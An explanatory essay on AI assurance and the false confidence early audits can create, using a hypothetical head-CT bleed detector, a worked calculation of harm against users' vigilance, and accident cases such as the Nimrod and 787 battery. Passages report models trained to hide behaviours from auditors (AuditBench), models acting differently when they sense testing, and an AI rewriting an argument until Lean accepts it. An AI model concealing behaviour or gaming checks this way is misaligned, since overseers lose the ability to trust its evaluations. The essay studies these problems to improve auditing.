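# False Confidence from Early Assurance of AI Products

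## What assurance can show, and when confidence in it is false

AI assurance means gathering evidence about whether an AI product is safe or reliable, and reporting what that evidence shows. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system behaves, evaluating its risks, and communicating the result. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the British market at over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024.

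Much of this work relies on methods that nobody has yet shown to be sound. If a product is announced as having passed a weak check, people may trust it more than the evidence allows and stop looking for faults they would otherwise have caught. But waiting for better methods may leave products in use with no check at all. Both concerns can be valid, for different products or for the same product at different times. A single hypothetical product is enough to show what determines which concern applies.

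### One product and five kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer tests a tool that flags CT scans of the head that show bleeding. The developer runs it on 2,000 scans on which specialists have already marked every bleed, and it finds 94% of the bleeds. The test supports a claim about those 2,000 scans, and about other scans to the extent that they resemble them. The result is weaker evidence of how well the tool would work at a hospital with older scanners or many more children among its patients.

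According to the UK guidance, formal verification establishes whether a system satisfies specific requirements, often by mathematical methods. For example, an engineer might prove that no change in brightness below some limit ever turns a flagged scan into an unflagged one. If engineers can get such a proof, it covers scans that nobody has taken yet, which no test can do. But it covers only the requirement as written, and a tool that never flags anything would also satisfy this requirement. Tests and proofs are both forms of verification, which means checking a product against a stated requirement.

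An audit covers more than the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. An auditor of the scan reader might ask how the company handles complaints from hospitals, who approves software updates, and whether any of the 2,000 test scans were also in the training data. A compliance audit reviews only whether the company follows its own policies and the law, and a company can do both and still sell a tool that misses bleeds.

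In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that audit findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, findings about the surrounding technical systems more slowly, and findings about governance slowest. For the scan reader, an accuracy measurement may no longer hold after the next update, while the rule that a named doctor must approve each update could remain in place for years.

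Certification is a formal statement by an assessor that a product or organisation met set criteria, so its value depends on those criteria. Gomez and colleagues note that developers of the most capable AI models hold security certificates such as ISO and SOC 2, which strengthen confidence in individual technical claims. They also note little evidence that assurance extends to how the whole company governs its risks. A hospital that finds such a certificate on the scan reader's web page learns something about how the company guards data, but nothing about how well the product detects bleeds.

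The checklist is the least demanding of these instruments. Someone, often at the developer, ticks boxes to confirm that a risk assessment exists, that a document describes the training data, and that a contact address works. A completed checklist shows that the paperwork exists. Some developers also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its advantage is that critics can see which evidence is meant to support each step of the argument.

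### Who reads the result

The radiologist who uses the tool wants to know whether to look again at a scan it did not flag, and the hospital's purchasing office wants to know whether to buy this tool or a rival's. According to a 2021 post on a UK government blog, ministers need assurance that AI systems comply with the law, while the people affected need to know enough about a system to exercise their rights.

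Insurers are the newest readers of assurance reports. In October 2026 the AICPA, the American accountants' body, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that they present it as an independent review of business risk from AI systems. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models. An insurer covering a thousand hospitals can tolerate a fair number of defective tools if its premiums account for them, and claims will lead it to adjust the premiums if they don't. An individual patient harmed by a defective tool can't spread that harm across other cases.

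The conclusions that the phrase "independently assessed" can support depend on the version, properties and conditions the assessment covered, but each of these readers may be tempted to take the phrase as an answer to their own question. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in high standards for it. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) warns that when an assessment leaves out important risks, buyers may take a favourable report on part of a system as approval of the whole.

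Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, and describe four ways in which it happens. Each has a counterpart in the scan reader:

- The assessor examines the flagship product, and the hospital buys a cheaper variant.
- The assessor examines one configuration, and the hospital's own staff later change the threshold at which the tool raises a flag.
- The tool is sound by itself, but the software around it sends every unflagged scan to the bottom of the queue, where a missed bleed waits longest.
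- The product is secure, while the servers that hold the model and its training data are not.

The original finding is not wrong in any of these cases. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* gives a real case of narrow scope, a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to cover too little to change employers' behavior much. Accountants have long faced a version of this problem. They use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the more limited job auditors actually take on.

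Warranted confidence is the degree of belief in a product's safety that the evidence supports. The UK guidance calls much the same idea "justified trust". False confidence is belief beyond what the evidence supports, and it can arise without anyone lying, such as when someone reads a true report too quickly.

One remedy is to publish a grade for the assessment's depth alongside its result. Brundage and colleagues propose four such assurance levels. The lowest is a review of one system over a few weeks that relies heavily on what the company chooses to supply. It can catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch deception. At the highest level, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that auditors could already work at the lowest level, that the next would become practical during the year, and that the top two were not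 yet feasible. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a prototype report with four ratings, the worst of which means that the assessor had too little access to evaluate the system. If any stage of the system's life cycle gets that rating, so does the whole system. This rule is good because it prevents readers from mistaking a gap in the evidence for a mild criticism.

### What makes a method immature

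People use "immature" to describe at least three separate defects in assurance methods, and a method may have any one of them without the others.

Nobody knows what share of defective products the method would catch. In principle, this could be measured by planting faults and counting how many the assessors find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this for language models in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess to those behaviours, and had an automated investigator audit them with different tools. Success varied greatly with the training method. Models that acquired the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than models that acquired it from demonstrations, and better training against confession made auditing harder still. Even a measured catch rate therefore applies only to the kind of fault tested, and natural faults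 may not resemble planted ones.

For most methods, no such measurement exists. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* cites a finding from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, written by more than a hundred experts, that current evaluation techniques often fail to predict real-world performance. Some models also behave differently depending on who they think is testing them. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes work from August 2026 by the non-profit lab Transluce, which kept the tasks the same and varied who the model believed it was talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An examiner may therefore be measuring behavior that ordinary users do not see.

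Two competent assessors can examine the same AI scan reader and disagree about whether it passes, because no one has settled how many missed bleeds are too many, or in which patients. The UK guidance states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A few standards for AI assessment exist, but Krywko reported in September 2026 that there was still none for what a rigorous AI audit involves. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that leading AI companies in the US agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, before the January dates they set for the control standards.

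**No qualified or independent assessors.** In 2024 the UK guidance found no chartered professional body focused on AI assurance. The following year the UK government committed to convening a consortium to work towards a future profession, and to drawing up a framework of the skills it would need. The accountancy institute ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* lists shortages of talent and skills among the huge challenges facing assessors. The British roadmap considers the market too young for general requirements to certify assessors, as the law firm Wiggin (2025) points out, though certification would be the obvious fix.

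Auditors' independence is a separate problem from their skill. Brundage and colleagues found, as of December 2025, that evaluators depended on AI companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Desai complains that the White House accord of 29 September 2026 calls for independent assessments without defining what independence requires. Moving auditors into the companies gives them better access but can weaken their independence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors with a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks come to see the staff as friends.

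People who rely on an assurance method can see some of its defects but not others. A purchasing office can look up whether a standard exists and whether the assessor is accredited, but not how often the check catches problems if nobody has measured it. A check with a published standard, accredited assessors and an unmeasured detection rate will therefore look mature to almost everyone who relies on it, and this combination is probably the most likely to mislead.

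### A worked example

Suppose developers build 1,000 scan readers, and 200 of them have a serious defect. A check catches half of the defective tools and fails 10% of the sound ones. Only tools that pass go on sale.

Of the 200 defective tools, 100 pass. Of the 800 sound tools, 720 pass. Hospitals can therefore buy 820 tools, of which 100 are defective, and the chance that a tool with a pass has a defect is 100/820, or 12.2%. In general, if *p* is the share of defective tools, *d* the share of those that the check catches, and *f* the share of sound tools that it wrongly fails,

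P(defect | pass) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The pass is useful evidence, since it lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to 12.2%. But a reader who assumes that the check catches 95% of defective tools would expect only 10 of them to pass, alongside the same 720 sound ones, and would put the chance of a defect at 10/730, or 1.4%. The reader's arithmetic is correct, but the result is too low by a factor of about nine because the certificate did not state what share of defective tools the check catches, and the reader guessed wrong.

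This mistaken belief does damage when it changes vigilance, which is how closely a user or regulator keeps checking a product for errors. Suppose that radiologists who stay alert catch 60% of defective tools before anyone comes to harm. With no check before sale, all 1,000 tools are sold, users catch 120 of the 200 defective ones, and the other 80 do harm, which is 8% of the tools sold. With the check, 820 tools are sold, of which 100 are defective. If users stay as alert as before, 40 of the tools sold do harm, or 4.9%. If users stop checking, all 100 defective tools do harm, or 12.2%.

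| Situation | Defective tools that users catch | Tools sold that do harm |
|---|---|---|
| No check, alert users | 60% | 8.0% |
| Check, equally alert users | 60% | 4.9% |
| Check, break-even point | 34% | 8.0% |
| Check, users who stop checking | 0% | 12.2% |

Setting 12.2% × (1 − *v*) equal to 8%, where *v* is the share of defective tools that users still catch, gives a break-even *v* of about 34%. Users can relax from catching 60% of defective tools to catching about 34% before the check leaves them worse off than no check.

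A reader who believes the 1.4% figure has good reason to relax completely, because on that belief even a radiologist who checks nothing faces less harm than the earlier 8% and saves hours. This reasoning would be sound if the check really caught 95% of defects. With the other numbers fixed, it stays sound for any check that catches more than about 69%, but at a catch rate of 50%, relaxing raises harm by half. Some users may relax without reasoning about it, through automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated system's output, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. How far people do either is an empirical question that the example does not answer.

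The figures in this example are illustrative. It treats all serious defects as equally harmful and assumes that a defect does no harm once a user has caught it. It ignores the 80 sound tools that the check keeps from patients. It also holds the share of defective tools at 20% with or without a check. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers who expect an outside review may fix their products beforehand, which would count in the check's favour.

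The result also depends on two other assumptions. The first is that hospitals replace each rejected tool with one that passed, which makes the percentage of sold tools that do harm the right measure. If hospitals go without instead, the total number of harmful tools is what counts, and the break-even point falls to 20%. The second is that users are as good at catching the defects the check misses as they are at catching the rest. If the check finds only obvious defects that an alert radiologist would have noticed anyway, the same 80 tools do harm as before, but now among 820 sold, so the rate rises to 9.8% even though users are as alert as before.

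### Three things that can wait

"Wait until the methods are sound" could mean delaying use of the technique, public claims that rest on it, or the release of the product. In the example, these delays have quite different results.

If developers delay the check but release the tools anyway, harm stays at 8%, so the delay is hardly cautious, though people sometimes defend it that way.

If developers run the check, hold back the tools that fail and say nothing in public about the passes, users have no new reason to relax, and harm falls to 4.9%. Similar practices already exist. Gomez and colleagues describe an internal audit function that reports to the company's own board. British and American government institutes have tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. Nobody had to advertise a pass for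 that to happen. But when passes are kept private, buyers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one who makes the same promises more cheaply, and a company that gets no credit for a check may quietly drop it.

Delaying the release prevents any harm the tool would cause, but also any benefit. Meanwhile, the hospital keeps reading scans as it did before and still misses some bleeds. Whether patients gain from the delay depends on how many bleeds it misses. The example does not include that number, and arguments about assurance seldom do.

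A developer could qualify its public claim by publishing the pass together with the catch rate and the date of the version the assessor examined, or by admitting that nobody has measured the catch rate. A hospital that knew the check caught only half of defective tools could calculate the 12.2% itself, and would have a reason to keep its radiologists looking.

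## The case for waiting until the methods are sound

In the worked example, a check that catches half of the defective tools does good as long as users don't relax too far. But if a check fails sound and defective tools at the same rate, so that *d* = *f*, the chance that a tool with a pass has a defect is *p*, the same 20% as before the check. If users then relax at all, more of the tools sold do harm than if nobody had checked.

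People who argue for waiting suspect that much assurance, in AI and in older industries, comes close to this and still reassures its readers. They object to what people conclude from a test, or to what organisations do with the paperwork, but few of them oppose testing itself.

### How an audit can excuse harm

When Goodman and Trehu wrote *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022), governments were adopting or considering mandatory audits of systems that make decisions about people, hoping to make firms and public agencies answer for the harm these systems cause. Goodman and Trehu think the audits will not achieve this as long as nobody agrees on what "audit" means. They argue that a poor audit creates a "permission structure" around a poor system and so excuses the harm it was supposed to reduce, a problem they call audit washing.

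The scan reader shows how this harm could arise. Suppose the tool misses a bleed and the patient dies. If the tool was never audited, the hospital has to explain why it trusted it. If it was audited, the hospital can produce the report, and the dispute is then about whether its staff followed procedure. The audit therefore gives the hospital less reason to ask whether the tool is any good. This can happen even if nobody lies or forges a compliance report, and even if every radiologist ignores the certificate.

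Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) write in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* that a company's internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing". They have more confidence in outside audits, but only where credible standards exist, and they don't trust the industry to write those standards.

### Why a written standard may not be enough

Manheim and colleagues doubt that having somebody else write the missing standard would work, because the standard would stay fixed while AI products changed. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and gained the ability to read and generate images. A standard written for the first version would have been badly out of date by the last. Larger models can also gain abilities that nobody forecast, and users find new ways to use them, some of them harmful.

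Even an unchanged model can become riskier when other people build on it. Developers once assumed that a model that only produces text could not carry out a long project by itself. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT used several instances of a model to pursue multi-step plans. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit had tested for this. They add that tests can leak. For example, OpenAI secretly had access to the questions and many of the answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that outsiders used to compare models.

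They therefore propose an audit standards board, modeled on the bodies that oversee accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines. The board would keep revising audit methods. Its auditors would examine how a company collects data, trains a model and monitors it after release, and whether the staff take safety seriously. American aviation assessments already include something similar, with questions for employees about how much safety matters in their work.

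In the 2024 version of the paper, Manheim and colleagues called the creation of audit standards "actively harmful". By 2025 they had softened this to the view that current approaches can be harmful, which is easier to defend. An outdated standard will miss new faults, which makes it useless but not necessarily harmful. The harm they describe is mostly that inconsistent standards scatter effort, and they do not measure whether having a standard makes anyone trust a product more. An audit standards board would not settle how the public interprets its audits either, since accountants have had standard setters for decades and still have an expectations gap.

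### A correct verdict on the wrong claim

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on the auditor's judgement altogether. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets a developer prove a statement about a secret model without revealing the model. The maker of the scan reader could prove that the tool found 94% of the bleeds in a given set of scans, and the hospital would not have to take anyone's word for the figure.

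*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) examines the assumptions researchers make when they turn a governance problem into one a computer can check. They have to simplify the problem to do this, and the paper identifies systematic fallacies in how they simplify it. These fallacies leave loopholes that a dishonest developer can exploit while outsiders continue to trust the process.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a paper on checking scientific results, draws a distinction that helps to locate the loopholes. It separates the claim (what an author states in words), the artefact (what the computer runs) and the verdict (what the tool reports). A sound tool guarantees that the verdict is right about the artefact, but no tool guarantees that the artefact matches the claim.

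The hospital wants to know whether the scan reader finds bleeds in the hospital's patients, but the artefact is a score on a fixed set of scans. A developer who knows which scans those are can train the tool on them, or pick a set in which the bleeds are large and obvious, and the proof succeeds either way. The mismatch can also arise without dishonesty. When an AI system translates an argument for the proof checker Lean, and success means only that Lean accepts the result, the system keeps revising until Lean does. That rewards replacing the author's argument with a different one.

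This objection is serious. People want cryptographic proofs because they don't trust the developer, so a loophole that only a dishonest developer would use undermines the proofs where they are most needed. But Paris and colleagues make a conceptual argument. It can show that a developer could cheat and still pass, but not how many buyers would believe the pass or what they would have done without it. Paris and colleagues also want the field to combine technical checks with other kinds rather than stop its work.

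### Safety work that could not have found the fault

Safety engineers have known about this problem for longer. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term "probative blindness" for safety work that gives people confidence out of proportion to what it reveals about real problems. Rae and Alexander read the official reports on four accidents, identified each safety activity relevant to the cause, and asked whether it had changed what the decision-makers believed.

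One of the four concerned the Boeing 787. In January 2013 a lithium battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston, and nine days later another failed in flight. The battery manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had put every battery through a CT scanner to look for debris and wrinkles in the cells, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators found that the scanners could not show either kind of defect at the resolution settings used. When they took apart batteries already in service, they found many defects.

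GS Yuasa had also driven a steel nail through a cell to cause a short circuit. From one documented test, on a development unit and below the battery's maximum temperature, it concluded that a failure in one cell would not spread to the next. Thales, which designed the battery system, based its risk analysis on that conclusion. Boeing based its own analysis on Thales's, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, reviewed Boeing's. Reviewers at each stage were reassured by the earlier stages, all of which relied on the nail test. The analyses put the chance that a cell would vent smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 hours.

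An immature technique was to blame in that case, but not in all four. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its crew tested the cement seal at the bottom of the well by lowering the pressure in the drill pipe. The pressure rose again because the seal was leaking. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect" that nobody had heard of before, repeated the test on a different pipe, and counted that as a pass. In 2003, engineers used a computer model to estimate the damage from foam that had struck the space shuttle Columbia. The model predicted dangerous damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they believed the model overestimated damage, though they were also using it far outside the range for which it had been validated. In both cases people explained away a warning, and they could have done the same with a warning from a sounder method.

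Rae and Alexander suggest seven conditions that make this more likely, including a strong prior belief that the system is safe, a project in which success means finding no problems, and a lack of time or money to act on bad news. They rightly present these as hypotheses, because they started from four disasters, which cannot show how often safety work is blind when no accident follows.

### The Nimrod and the trouble with arguing for safety

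On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. According to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. The summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* adds that 40% of the hazards were still marked "Open" and another 30% "Unclassified". The people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

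Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case format invites confirmation bias. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) argues against regulating by safety case in the United States. Leveson (2014) summarises the objections on a mailing list for safety engineers and puts confirmation bias first. If a company asks its engineers to argue that a system is safe, they will look for evidence that it is and usually find some. A reviewer who reads the finished argument also starts from the case for safety. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research finding it extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias.

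Leveson also doubts that regulators could cope if each company chose its own form of argument, because they would need experts in every form. By Leveson's count, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as oil rigs and Norway had around 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. Leveson prefers prescriptive rules, which are based on past accidents, tell a company what to do, and leave it no choice about which evidence to present.

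Haddon-Cave drew a different lesson from the same crash. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the inquiry's finding that a carefully prepared safety case would have exposed the fire risk and saved the aircraft. Haddon-Cave (2017) still wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger. On this reading, the crash is evidence against poor safety cases and may support the use of good ones.

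In the same 2014 discussion, Peter Ladkin of the University of Bielefeld questioned the prescriptive alternative, asking why the engineers who review aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf would not suffer from confirmation bias too. Leveson holds that someone who follows a required process has no evidence to select, so the bias cannot arise. But when the 787 went through American aviation approval, neither Boeing's authorised reviewers nor the FAA's own engineers found the gap in the battery analysis. Nobody had used lithium batteries this way on an airliner before, so the FAA wrote nine special conditions and gave Boeing considerable freedom in how to show that it met them. Rules drawn from past accidents require a history of accidents, so regulators may not yet be able to write them for new technologies, including AI.

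Accident records do not settle the dispute over safety cases. Zotov (2021), in *Moving From SMS to Safety Case*, credits them with ending the recurrent major accidents in the North Sea oil industry. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* highlights Leveson's opposite claim, that industries which adopted safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Zotov's claim rests on a before-and-after account with no comparison group, while Leveson's compares oil rigs with safer kinds of work. Leveson has since called it "dicey at best" to link national accident rates to styles of regulation. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept the worry about confirmation bias but reject some of the other criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development. They point out that one could ask for proof that any safety activity is effective, though few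 activities could meet that standard.

### Would anyone look harder without the check?

The critics would hold back different things, and different evidence would satisfy them.

| Critics | What they would hold back | What would end the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Goodman and Trehu | Public claims that rest on audits | Audit standards that are adequate and well understood |
| Manheim and colleagues | Public claims that rest on fixed standards or on the industry's own audits | A standards board that revises methods as AI changes |
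| Paris and colleagues | Public claims that rest on technical verification alone | Rigorous verification that includes non-technical checks |
| Leveson | The technique itself, as a basis for American regulation | A scientific comparison in favour of safety cases, and answers on bias, expertise and staffing |
| Rae and Alexander | Nothing | Studies of ordinary safety work showing which activities change beliefs and designs |

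The list does not include delaying product releases, which weakens the case for waiting. If products go on sale anyway, a weak check is worse than none only where people would have examined the products more carefully without it, and the critics seldom try to show this.

The best evidence that they sometimes would comes from another accident that Rae and Alexander discuss. In February 2009 the Australian government announced subsidies for home insulation. Industry representatives soon told officials about deaths in New Zealand during the installation of foil insulation. The officials held risk workshops, hired consultants, and by April had finished a risk register that left out training, competence and workplace safety, and recorded less about the danger than they had already heard. Four installers died, two of them electrocuted when they fixed foil with metal staples. In a smaller example,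 a team on the Deepwater Horizon was ready to examine the cement by another method, but flew back to shore after a decision to rely on the pressure test alone.

The Nimrod case supports the opposite conclusion. The ministry already believed the aircraft was safe before the safety case was written, and the design flaws had by then lain dormant for decades. *XV230 Chapter 13*, from the same inquiry, describes how reorganisation and savings targets had meanwhile made airworthiness a lower priority for the ministry. Without a safety case, the ministry would have held the same belief and made the same cuts, and would have had one less occasion to examine the fuel system. At most, the paperwork used up money and engineers' time. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that it did divert resources from managing safety, which would support Leveson's argument if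 anyone could show that the ministry would otherwise have spent them on inspections.

The alternative to a weak audit of an AI product is often the developer's own word. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule graded 412 claims about AI systems from model cards (developers' descriptions of their models) and published evaluation reports. Only 26.3% of the safety claims had good support, and 28.1% had none. Buyers who read these documents instead of an audit report are not obviously better protected from false confidence.

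Imperfect audits can also increase scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, credits outside audits with a pivotal role in stirring up campaigns against harmful AI, including the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 investigation of risk scores in criminal sentencing. However, these audits published faults, whereas audit washing depends on publishing passes. An examiner can find a real fault with a crude method but learns very little from finding none, so critics have good reason to object when that is announced as a result.

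The case for waiting is weaker on timing. Goodman and Trehu set their condition in 2022, and it was still unmet four years later, while developers kept releasing products. Supporters of an early start would rather grade each assessment by its depth than wait for such a standard.

The case for waiting is therefore most convincing where someone competent is already checking and might stop because of an early assurance. A radiologist who reads every scan is in that position, as the insulation trade's representatives were in 2009. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool usually has no such person, and without even a weak audit, probably no one would be checking the tool.

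## The case for starting early and improving in stages

The result of the worked example is much better where nobody was checking the product anyway, as with the rejected job applicant. If users catch no defective tools either way, 20% of the tools sold do harm without a check and 12.2% do harm with one. A check that catches only half of the defective tools therefore cuts the rate of harm by about two fifths, and no drop in users' own checking offsets the gain.

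People who want to start early think much AI use resembles this case. Developers release products whether or not anyone has a sound way to examine them, so the alternative to a poor check is often no check. They also argue that assessors and standards improve only through use, so a field that waits for sound methods may wait a very long time. They disagree among themselves about what assessors may announce in the meantime.

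### Testing without a standard

In Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, auditors who stand to earn fees from AI assurance argue that missing standards are no reason to delay it. Their example is a fictional lender, SmartLoan, whose AI tool scores loan applicants and tells rejected ones what would have changed the result, such as earning €500 more a month. An auditor can test that statement without an international standard by resubmitting the application with the extra €500 and seeing whether the tool approves it. The auditor can also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail and check whether the decisions differ. A contradiction found by either test is a real fault, even if the method is crude.

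If the auditor finds no contradiction, it is harder to decide what they may conclude. The auditors writing in Compact would choose criteria to suit each system and rely on professional judgement. They admit this could make audits inconsistent and suggest recognised frameworks as a remedy. But two of the frameworks they name are ISO standards for how a company manages AI, and they consider these standards insufficient for judging an individual system under the EU's AI Act.

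### What assessors learn from practice

In *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTAU) describes how certification in sustainability and cybersecurity has kept changing, as people adjusted some schemes, introduced new ones and dropped others. In sustainability, scandals helped bring about wider reform, and RTAU urges governments not to wait for scandals in AI. It also warns against setting the entry requirements for assessors so high that they shut out start-ups with better techniques.

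This history shows that schemes change, but they may not get better at finding faults. An assessor learns from a missed defect only if somebody reports the harm and traces it back to the assessment. In the worked example, 100 defective scan-reading tools pass. If hospitals never report the bleeds those tools miss, the assessor's catch rate could be the same after ten years of practice. With good reporting, practice could raise the catch rate. If it rose from 50% to 90%, the chance that a tool with a pass had a defect would fall from 12.2% to 2.7%.

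AI has little of the necessary reporting. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with aviation, where incident reporting is mandatory, and with medicines, where regulators track side effects after approval. The United States has no standard, compulsory channel for reporting AI failures. Assessors can get some feedback without such a channel by planting faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did, but someone has to pay for that, and clients don't usually ask for it.

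### Building a market now

The British roadmap of September 2025 is the most developed official attempt to start early. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1 billion in 2024, could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption came down. It particularly wanted more third-party firms, which were a small part of the market and could do assurance work that many developers lacked the skills to do in-house.

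*Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that DSIT admitted it was unclear what standards AI assurance should meet and that the national accreditation body had accredited none of the existing certifications. According to ICAEW, assessors also struggled to get information from developers and to keep up with new AI capabilities. A hospital that wanted to hire an assessor in 2025 therefore had few ways to tell a good firm from a bad one.

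The department considered three remedies: registering or certifying individual professionals, certifying assessment processes, and accrediting whole firms. BABL AI's *UK Roadmap Targets Quality, Skills, and Innovation* reports that the department prioritised individual professionals and left the other two for the longer term. The market was still too young, Wiggin reports, for the general requirements that certifying firms would need, but a code of ethics and a list of skills can come sooner. BCS's *AI assurance leading the AI profession responsibly* welcomes the plan for the government's consortium, which will include professional bodies like BCS, to develop the code and recommend routes to registration.

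The order makes some sense, because an examiner can test a person's training even while methods are changing. But even a well-trained assessor will miss half of the defective scan readers if the check catches only half of them. Registration could also make a check whose accuracy nobody has measured look more mature than it is. The roadmap's most direct step to improve the methods is a proposed AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways of testing.

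UKAS, the UK's national accreditation body, has been developing accreditation for organisations that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how companies manage AI. The first officially backed certificates may therefore give little direct evidence of whether a product works.

A more basic worry is the market's purpose. In the roadmap's foreword, the minister, Feryal Clark, presented assurance as a way to build confidence in AI, speed its adoption and help the economy grow. But good assurance would sometimes do the opposite, since a competent assessment of a bad product should make people less willing to buy it. The market could reach £18.8 billion whether or not the confidence it sells is warranted.

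### The argument for a certificate that buyers can use

Papakonstantinou and colleagues give the fuller economic argument for independent certification. They start from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons", in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Buyers discount every seller's claims equally, so a developer that spends heavily on safety cannot charge more for it. Openness does not solve the problem and may make it worse, because a developer that documents a weakness reveals it to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a rival that keeps quiet avoids that exposure.

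Investors seem to be in the same position. In a small 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were more likely to succeed financially, but only 14% rated themselves as good at assessing the risks.

They propose a certificate with several tiers, issued by an institution with no conflict of interest with the AI industry. The lowest tier would rely mainly on evidence that responsible companies already produce, and higher tiers would require evidence that the system benefits people once in use. The certifier would revise the thresholds as methods improved. None of the ten existing schemes and standards they compare requires evidence of benefit, so an AI that reads medical scans could satisfy several of them without improving anyone's care.

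Advocates of starting early take their models from other industries. LEED, a rating for green buildings, has four levels and gives partial credit, so a building can earn a certificate without being perfect on any single criterion. SOC 2, the data-security standard, spread without being required by law because corporate customers began to demand it from suppliers. These examples are good reasons to expect that an AI certificate could catch on, but the spread of SOC 2 is not evidence that such a certificate would be right about the products.

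Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer the objection that the measurements needed for certification do not exist yet. They say the leading AI companies already hold plenty of evidence, including test results, monitoring logs and incident records, and that certifiers would mostly need to standardise and check it.

This reply addresses the quantity of evidence better than its quality. Elsewhere, the same paper criticizes current evaluations for examining models in isolation and at a single moment, and warns that they may mislead because capable systems can tell when they are being tested. Much of the evidence independently checked at the lowest tier would come from such evaluations. The check would still be worth having, since it could stop a developer from inventing a result or hiding a bad one, but it would not turn a test score into evidence about patients. The reply also relies on the evidence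 that leading AI companies have on file, and a small firm that makes AI scan readers may have much less.

The other objection is that safety rules should come from law rather than from a voluntary scheme. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that law has more force and democratic authority, but they think it moves too slowly to shape a fast-changing market, and would use certification until legislators catch up. The EU's postponement of some duties under its AI Act partly supports this view. Still, an interim certificate could become an excuse for not legislating, although at least one large developer publicly wants both. OpenAI's *AI policy window* asks for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, and meanwhile supports California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors.

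### Starting early and claiming less

Brundage and colleagues also want audits to begin now, but they want auditors to state how weak each audit is, using the four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels rate the audit, not the safety of the product. Brundage and colleagues note that an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, "limited assurance", the auditor mostly queries the model from outside, as a customer's software would, but can also try several versions, read the model's written reasoning and switch safety filters on and off. The company also supplies an organisation chart, some documents and formal statements about how it trained the model. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and interviews a few key staff. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks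 of testing turned up no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The auditor would miss abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, undisclosed models, gaps between what the company writes and what it does, and any deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues concede that in some other fields this would not count as an audit.

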